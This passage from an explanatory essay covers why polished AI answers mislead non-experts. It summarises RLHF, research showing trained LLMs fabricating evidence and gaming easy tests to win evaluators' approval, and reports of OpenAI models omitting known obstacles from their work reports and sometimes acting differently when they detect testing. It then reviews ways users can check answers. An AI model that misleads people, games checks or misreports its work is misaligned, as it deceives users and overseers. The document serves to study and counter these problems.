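Before LLMs, employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because the workers who wrote them had put in more effort, and workers who put in more effort did better work. Those workers still did better work in the later period, but employers could no longer identify them by their proposals. The last row covers only workers who were hired. There were just 1,659 of them in the later period, but that is enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

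Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that employers on the same site adapted quickly. After the site launched its AI writing tool in April 2023, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether its writer got a reply fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among experienced employers. It also affected letters that workers had written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers paid more attention to workers' ratings from past jobs. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so the tool may not be the only cause of these changes. The paper found no change in how many jobs workers completed.

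People can therefore learn to discount polish, at least under good conditions. The average job in that study attracted about 51 bids, so employers could see that everyone's letters had improved at once, and they later saw the work. The homeowner, by contrast, reads only one answer about her circuit breaker and may never find out that her wiring is unsafe.

### How training on human preferences works

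An LLM becomes fluent in its first stage of training. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make its answers more like the ones people prefer.

It starts with raters, who see a question with two answers and choose the better one. A second AI system, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, $r$, and developers adjust it until the scores fit the raters' choices as well as possible according to a formula like this:

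$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Finally, the LLM writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model does the scoring because paying people to rate every answer would be slow and expensive.

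No step in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. Correctness raises the score only if raters notice it, and raters miss errors for the same reasons other readers do. Suppose raters compare a plain right answer with a polished wrong one. Those who spot the error choose the right answer. The others think both are right, and 80% of them choose the polished one.

| Raters who spot the error | Comparisons won by the polished wrong answer | Right answer's lead in reward |
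|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | +2.4 |
| 50% | 40% | +0.4 |
| 20% | 64% | −0.6 |

Training favours the right answer if the raters know about wiring, but the wrong one if they know as little about it as the homeowner does.

Better raters would not make polish a sign of correctness again, though. Even experts may prefer the more readable of two correct answers, so training would still reward polish. An LLM can put clear headings on any answer, even when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly and can't work the answer out, so training tends to polish wrong answers as well as right ones.

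### Raters' preference for style

There is evidence that real raters reward style. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. It also cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues that trained an LLM using a reward model based on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The LLM learned to write longer answers, and their quality fell.

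The same preferences can affect public rankings. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two LLMs' answers. Wen and colleagues note that such votes often come from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each vote. Companies use the results to advertise their models, and developers can use the votes to train reward models.

A leaderboard can correct for style by adding a term to its ranking formula that accounts for differences in length and formatting between the two answers. The adjusted formula estimates how often each LLM would win if both wrote answers of the same length with the same number of headings. Chatbot Arena has adopted such a correction. It can stop an LLM from rising in the rankings just by writing more, but an LLM whose errors nobody notices will still rank too high because the votes don't reflect those errors.

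### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes LLMs better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. In one task, a small LLM answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, an LLM wrote short programs, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to test each one.

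The researchers trained the reading LLM in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the LLM for passing the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
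|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points in both versions of the reading task and by 18 in programming, while the LLMs became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the LLM was right about half the time, so a person who approved every answer would have been wrong about half the time. The evaluators were wrong more often than that, so too much trust alone can't explain their errors.

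Before training, the reading LLM sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it made up more believable evidence, including statistics. Programs written after training had fewer separate parts and were harder to read, but they more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Training can therefore make errors harder to find without making the work look any better.

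Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but during training the code cut them to fewer than 500. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the cut ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two options and the LLM's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true.

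An LLM trained this way has little to learn except how to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the resulting LLM gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the LLM and the reward model, switched to a newer LLM that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. The LLM's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of the reward rising while accuracy fell. With the full stories, the LLM could earn a higher reward by answering correctly.

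The correction leaves some questions open. When the researchers restored the cut stories but kept the newer LLM, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain that pattern. They also did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the corrected LLM's remaining wrong answers were more convincing than before. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The researchers did not re-run that task with these issues fixed.

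Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion, replying that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because real raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long text. But their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the setup as standard practice. The defence also fits the reward model better than the LLM, because a rater may well lack the facts, but a developer would normally make sure that the LLM has the text it is answering questions about.

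The original results are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and better evidence about an extreme case in which neither the LLM nor its judge has the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives LLMs an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Rewarding correctness and admitted uncertainty

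Developers don't have to rely on raters' impressions when a computer can check the answer. Wen and colleagues also trained LLMs on whether their answers were actually correct, for instance by running each program through all of its tests. Those LLMs became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. This approach suits mathematics, code and questions with known answers, but it is harder to apply to advice about a particular house, because there is no stored answer to check against.

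Another approach is to reward an LLM for admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues, who blamed current tests for encouraging guesses, propose stating a confidence threshold, $t$, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the LLM's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

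which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An LLM that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. One that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

If this worked, "I don't know" would become more common as the chance of error rose, so users could judge the risk of error from it, which they can't do from headings and fluent prose. It would do nothing about wrong answers that the LLM is confident in.

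### Obstacles missing from finished work

LLMs increasingly work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and then report what they did. This gives them a new way to produce work that looks better than it is. Suppose the homeowner uploads a year of electricity bills and asks for a report on solar panels. The agent can't open the file, so it uses the average household's consumption and doesn't tell her. The report looks the same as it would have with her real figures.

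An expert might not catch this either. A solar engineer would question five hours of full sun a day in a cloudy town, but an average household's consumption is believable for her house. The engineer would have to compare the report with her bills to find the error, and nothing in the report would give the engineer a reason to do that.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether its models hide or misrepresent obstacles that keep them from completing a task. In September 2026, the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that one reason was that the model sometimes did not accurately report what it had and had not done.

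The two models that OpenAI released in November still had this problem. Their system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this happened in two of the tests, and the models omitted obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could evidently report many of these obstacles when told to.

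Preference training could encourage such omissions, because a rater who sees only the final report may prefer one that doesn't mention a missing file. The test results don't show whether that is the cause. The rate in everyday use may also differ, since OpenAI warns that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

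## What helps users who cannot judge the content themselves

A homeowner can't tell from an AI agent's solar report that the agent never opened her electricity bills. She needs a way to find the mistake that doesn't depend on her knowing solar engineering.

Some remedies give users evidence, such as a red mark on a doubtful figure. Others, such as a warning that chatbots make mistakes, make users more willing to object. A third kind makes the outcome depend less on users' judgement, for instance by having an electrician check an answer about wiring. Evidence can raise users' d′, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. A general warning mostly shifts their criterion, the threshold for rejecting an answer, so they reject more wrong answers but also more right ones. Any remedy therefore needs testing on both right and wrong answers.

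### Answers that admit doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, ran an early test of whether it helps when an AI admits doubt. They gave 404 people in the US eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI system that was right on half of the questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. Everyone was free to search the web. The d′ values below come from the rates that the researchers estimated:

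| AI's answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedged | 33% | 12% | 0.8 |
| "I'm not sure, but" group: hedged | 52% | 11% | 1.3 |
| "I'm not sure, but" group: not hedged | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |
| "It's not clear, but" group: hedged | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |
| "It's not clear, but" group: not hedged | 33% | 5% | 1.2 |

Within each group, participants rejected more right and wrong answers when the AI hedged, and they got no better at telling them apart. This was expected, because the hedges were random and gave no information about which answers were wrong. But participants who saw "I'm not sure" on some answers did better on all answers, hedged or not, than people who never saw a hedge, getting 73% of the questions right overall compared with 64%. The hedges may have reminded them to check, since they reported more web searches after a hedged answer.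 The impersonal wording had a smaller effect on overall accuracy that was not statistically significant.

A fourth group had no AI and searched the web for almost every question. On questions the AI got wrong, this group answered 65% correctly, far more than any group that saw the AI's answers. On questions the AI got right, it answered 78% correctly, compared with 88% for people who saw unhedged answers. At these rates, people would do better with the AI than without it if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time, as a good current model might well be.

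Hedges should work better if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, as Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggested.

### Marking the doubtful parts

Readers can't tell from a hedge at the start of an answer which part to check. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested whether colour could show them. Participants had to choose the car in each pair with more cargo space relative to its length, for use in a delivery business. For one car, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, the LLM tended to wrongly give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

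In the first experiment, 47% of LLM users chose correctly on the question about this car, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the LLM asked it to check the figure.

In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an LLM, but some saw measurements in red if the LLM had assigned those measurements a probability of 50% or less. Accuracy on the question where the LLM made an error was 26% without colour, 53% with red and 58% when high-confidence measurements also appeared in green. Accuracy on two easier questions stayed high in every group, so the colours helped people catch an error without noticeably leading them to reject correct answers.

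The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among those who began the faulty question by asking the LLM for the full comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours sent a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of the 19 who did not see them.

However, these conditions were very favourable. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the LLM the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the faulty question, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. It might also assign high confidence to a wrong figure, which would then appear in green.

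Highlighting was less useful in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024). They gave 400 people law school admission questions and photographs of jars of beans to count, along with good or bad advice from GPT-4o. On the law school questions, marking the LLM's improbable words led participants to reject more bad advice. They also seemed to reject more good advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. On the jars, they became more reluctant to adopt good advice in full.

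The reason may be what the colours marked, since a low probability is a better sign of a possible error for some words than for others. If an LLM gives the number 47 a low probability, the alternatives are probably other numbers, most of which would change the answer. But a low probability for "therefore" may only mean that "so" was also likely.

A factuality score measures how well each statement in an answer agrees with a source document. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 IBM employees answers containing errors, first plain and then with the scores displayed in six ways. In the first experiment, about half of the answer was wrong. Average trust in the AI system rose from 2.6 out of 7 for the plain version to between 3.2 and 3.6 with the scores, although the answer was the same. In the second experiment, all but one of the displays raised trust.

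People may reasonably place more trust in a system that points out its own errors, but Do and colleagues did not measure whether participants found more errors or doubted more correct statements. It is also unclear whether the scores made the text easier to check. Participants preferred having every phrase coloured by its score. They found this easier to check than plain text in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, where numerical scores on individual words made checking harder.

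The researchers suggest that the scores adjusted trust in the right direction, because trust fell among participants who had first thought the answer accurate and rose among the rest. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and only 30 of the 208 participants had first thought the answer accurate. The scores were also more reliable than a real system's would be, because the researchers knew where the errors were when they created the scores.

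### Warnings, pauses and answering first

Telling people to be suspicious of AI can backfire. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, reports on a study by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less reliable over time. Encouraging people to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

A milder warning did better in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. It told participants to verify the information because the LLM might not know their full situation. Those who saw it followed good advice more often and bad advice less often on the law school questions, but it did not help on the jar task. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, yet the warning was the only one of the three remedies to improve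 people's choices on either task. There were only two law school questions, so the benefit may not extend to others. Bo and colleagues also note that people may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

Their third remedy left out the LLM's conclusion, which forced people to slow down and work it out from the reasoning. People relied on themselves more when the advice was bad, but they took significantly longer. In the task with the jars, they also ignored more good advice by one measure, perhaps because finishing the calculation was too much trouble.

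Asking people to answer before they see the AI's response gives them something to compare it with. Bo and colleagues had every group do this, so their experiment can't show how much it helps, but it does show the limits of the approach. On the law school questions, participants got 36% right at first, compared with 20% for random guessing. After seeing the LLM's advice, they got 46% right, but they could have reached 62% if they had always picked the correct answer when either they or the LLM had it. Novices who answer first may notice that the AI's answer differs from theirs but not know which is right.

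Rewarding users for being careful may not solve this either, since participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study overestimated their scores even though accurate estimates would earn them a bonus.

*Adjust for Trust (2025)* describes a more selective approach, in which an LLM assistant's responses depend on how much the user trusts it. When trust was high, the assistant gave an argument for a different answer, and overreliance was 42%, compared with 56% without the argument. When trust was low, it gave an argument for its own answer, and underreliance was 44% instead of 65%. This approach avoids making every user more suspicious, but it requires a measure of each user's trust. Arguing for a different answer could also mislead a trusting user when the assistant's original answer was right.

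### Clarifying questions

Some chatbots now ask users what they want before answering. This can make the answer more suitable, but may also make users less likely to check it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people who asked an AI assistant to help with everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences.

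Each participant received three plans, two of which broke a requirement in the original request. In one of those two, the user needed a lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether she wanted to install it herself, and she said yes. It then recommended a lock she could install, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

Users don't need to know about locks to catch this, because the deadline was on the screen. Even so, participants named the broken requirement in only 38% of faulty replies without clarifying questions and 30% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who answered questions named 23% of the violations in parts of the plan that the questions had covered and 37% of those elsewhere, a significant difference. Getting the preference right may have distracted them from the missed deadline.

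The questions had a clearer effect on acceptance:

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance rose by about the same amount for good and bad plans, so participants became less inclined to object but not clearly worse at telling the two apart. Some of their objections were about taste rather than errors. Plans in the group with questions matched participants' stated preferences, so those participants had less to object to.

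At the end, Zheng and colleagues explained each violation and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had accepted the faulty part of the plan 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected something and 92% for those who said they had noticed nothing. People may misremember what they suspected, but a vague doubt seems to rarely stop them from accepting a faulty plan unless they can identify the problem.

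Factual errors may be even harder to catch than broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement, but only one caught a factual error that contradicted the linked source.

### Training

Lessons on how AI works can make people more suspicious without making them better at judging answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian high school students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT. Some first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. These students accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19% in the control group, a statistically significant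 difference.

A longer course with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Some of them attended a two-hour workshop on checking an LLM's answers and improving their own requests. Two days later, all the pupils used an LLM for six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of these requests left out important information.

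After accepting an incomplete request, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the LLM's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 vs. 10.3 out of 20). They were less willing to accept incomplete requests, but about as willing to accept good ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told good requests from incomplete ones, was higher (0.53 vs. 0.28), but the difference was not significant.

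The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop instead of choosing pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the later test. The two groups may therefore have differed in ability or motivation. A test after two days also does not show whether the habits last.

People's own ratings of their AI knowledge are a poor measure of whether training has worked. In Fernandes and colleagues' studies, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more. Clerc and colleagues found no reliable link between pupils' questionnaire answers and how they used the LLM. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that evidence for AI training among educators rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

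Training in the subject gives people something specific to check answers against. Kruger and Dunning's ten-minute lesson on card puzzles let weak students find most of their own mistakes. That experiment involved no AI, and evidence about AI users comes mostly from comparing people who already differ in experience. In *AI Knows Best? (2025)*, tutors and people without tutoring experience judged tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without reasons, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time, and the others 76%. When participants saw only the AI's reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

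### How experienced users check

In September 2026, Anthropic published *How people check Claude's work*, based on interviews by Claude with 129 people who had signed up for Anthropic's courses on using AI. Claude asked them to describe recent work and how they had checked it. About half (51%) described checking it against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, their own data, a colleague or another AI. About a tenth of those combined several checks.

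People usually checked code by running tests, research by comparing it with its sources, and writing by having a colleague read it. In ten accounts, people used a second AI to check work that called for subtle judgement.

Among the 62 people who named an obstacle to checking, the most common was lack of expertise. Anthropic had expected the main obstacle to be lack of time. Some people without technical training had built software with Claude and couldn't tell whether its code or design was good. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice.

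In the survey that followed, participants rated their confidence at 3.9 out of 5 for knowing when to check, 3.7 for judging whether an answer was correct, and 3.5 for judging whether it was complete. The lower rating for completeness makes sense because omissions are hard to notice.

Of the 18 people who gave substantial accounts of missing an error Claude had made, half said the experience had changed how they worked. Some now had Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation. Others approved each step of a long task before it continued, or had one AI agent do the work and others check parts of it. People can do all of this without becoming experts, but the interviews don't show whether these changes caught more errors.

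The participants were also unusual because they had volunteered for both a course and an interview, and about two-thirds of those who answered the survey used AI daily. Only 94 of the 129 finished the interview. People tend to remember dramatic mistakes better than dull ones, and they can't report mistakes they never found. An LLM sorted the answers into themes, and a person reviewed at least a tenth of each theme. Anthropic says the results describe only this group, so the 51% is not an estimate of how many users check overall.

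### Outside checks that a novice can make

An outside check reduces how much a novice has to judge, but it never removes the need for judgement entirely:

| Check | What she still needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open the source | Whether it is reliable, current and relevant to her case | The source contains the same error, or she misreads it |
| Run a test | What would happen if the answer were wrong | A wrong answer passes the test |
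| Ask an expert | What kind of expert to ask, and which facts to mention | The expert lacks an important fact or only skims the answer |
| Ask a second AI | How to settle a disagreement | Both AIs make the same error |

Sources can help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional LLM Theta. But *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites five experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

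Tests work well when they have a clear result and the user knows which cases to try. They are less reliable when the user tries only the simplest cases, a habit that Wen and colleagues noticed in people checking programs.

An expert knows what to look for within their field, but still needs the facts of the case. An electrician on the phone can explain why a larger breaker might be dangerous, but can't see the wires in the homeowner's wall. Experts can also answer a short, specific question more easily than they can review four pages.

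Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six trivia questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and recorded the websites they visited. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, which depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer itself. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not. However, the researchers had planted the chatbot's errors, so another AI was not especially likely to repeat them.

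The danger of shared errors is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that two AIs each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and that they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. The user treats any disagreement as a warning about the first AI's answer:

| Errors the AIs share | First AI's errors exposed | Its right answers questioned | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
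| 10 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 6% |
| 90 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 9% |

Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right if the two AIs share only 10 errors, the number expected by chance alone. If they share 90, agreement adds little, because the answers they agree on are wrong almost as often as the first AI's answers alone, which are wrong 10% of the time. In every row, the first AI is right in half of the disagreements, so the user still needs another way to settle them.

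Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how well LLMs repair mistakes that nobody has pointed out. They planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions. One error removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. When asked to improve the answers, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 43%. With feedback about the error, Gemini fixed 96% and Qwen fixed 78%.

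The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash choose between corrected and uncorrected answers. It chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could fix without help, but only 72% for those it could fix only with feedback. A second AI may therefore be least useful as a judge on the mistakes it would make itself. (Gemini 3 Flash had also planted the errors, so other mistakes might be easier or harder for it to find. These tests don't show how often it would object to a correct answer.)

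Anthropic recommends having a fresh Claude agent review another agent's work. A fresh agent has no earlier reasoning to bias its review, but it may have the same gaps in its knowledge, so a strong model from another company could be a better choice. The reviewing model should also get the original question without the first AI's answer. For example, if the first AI suggested replacing a 15-amp breaker with a 20-amp one, the user can ask the second model "Why does my breaker keep tripping?" Asking how to replace the breaker is likely to produce instructions rather than a different solution.

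### A worked check of the circuit-breaker advice

Suppose the homeowner's breaker trips whenever she runs a heater and a dehumidifier together, and the chatbot gives her four steps for replacing the 15-amp breaker with a 20-amp one. She can't tell whether this is safe, but she knows that electrical mistakes can cause fires.

That alone makes a check worthwhile. If she estimates only a 2% chance of a serious error, a 50% chance that checking would expose it, and $50,000 in harm if it goes unnoticed, the expected gain from checking is $500, much more than half an hour of her time costs.

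She first asks the chatbot, "What would have to be true for this to be safe?" It replies that the wires must be able to carry 20 amps. She needed no electrical knowledge to ask, and she now has one claim to check instead of four steps. This answer could also be wrong, so she checks the requirement in a breaker manufacturer's safety guide. She finds it there, along with a warning that wires on a 15-amp circuit are often too thin for a 20-amp breaker, a problem the original answer didn't address.

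Next, she looks at the labels on the two appliances. The heater uses 1,500 watts and the dehumidifier 600. Her guide explains that dividing watts by the supply voltage, 120 volts in her house, gives the current in amps:

$$\frac{1500+600}{120}=17.5$$

This is more than the breaker's 15-amp limit, so the breaker may be tripping as it should. She plugs the dehumidifier into a socket on a different circuit, and the tripping stops.

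Fitting the 20-amp breaker would probably have stopped the tripping too, but that would not have shown that the change was safe, because a 20-amp breaker allows 17.5 amps through whether or not the wires can carry it. Like turning over the 7 in Kruger and Dunning's card puzzle, the test would have given the same result either way.

She then describes the original problem to another company's AI, without mentioning the first one's advice. It tells her to reduce the load and not to fit a larger breaker. The two AIs disagree, but the safety guide and her calculation both support the second, so she doesn't have to choose based on which sounds more convincing.

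Finally, she phones an electrician and asks whether the wires on that circuit could take a 20-amp breaker. He says he would have to inspect them, and tells her to call back if the breaker trips again with only the heater running, since that could mean a fault. She still doesn't know how thick her wires are, so she leaves the 15-amp breaker in place.
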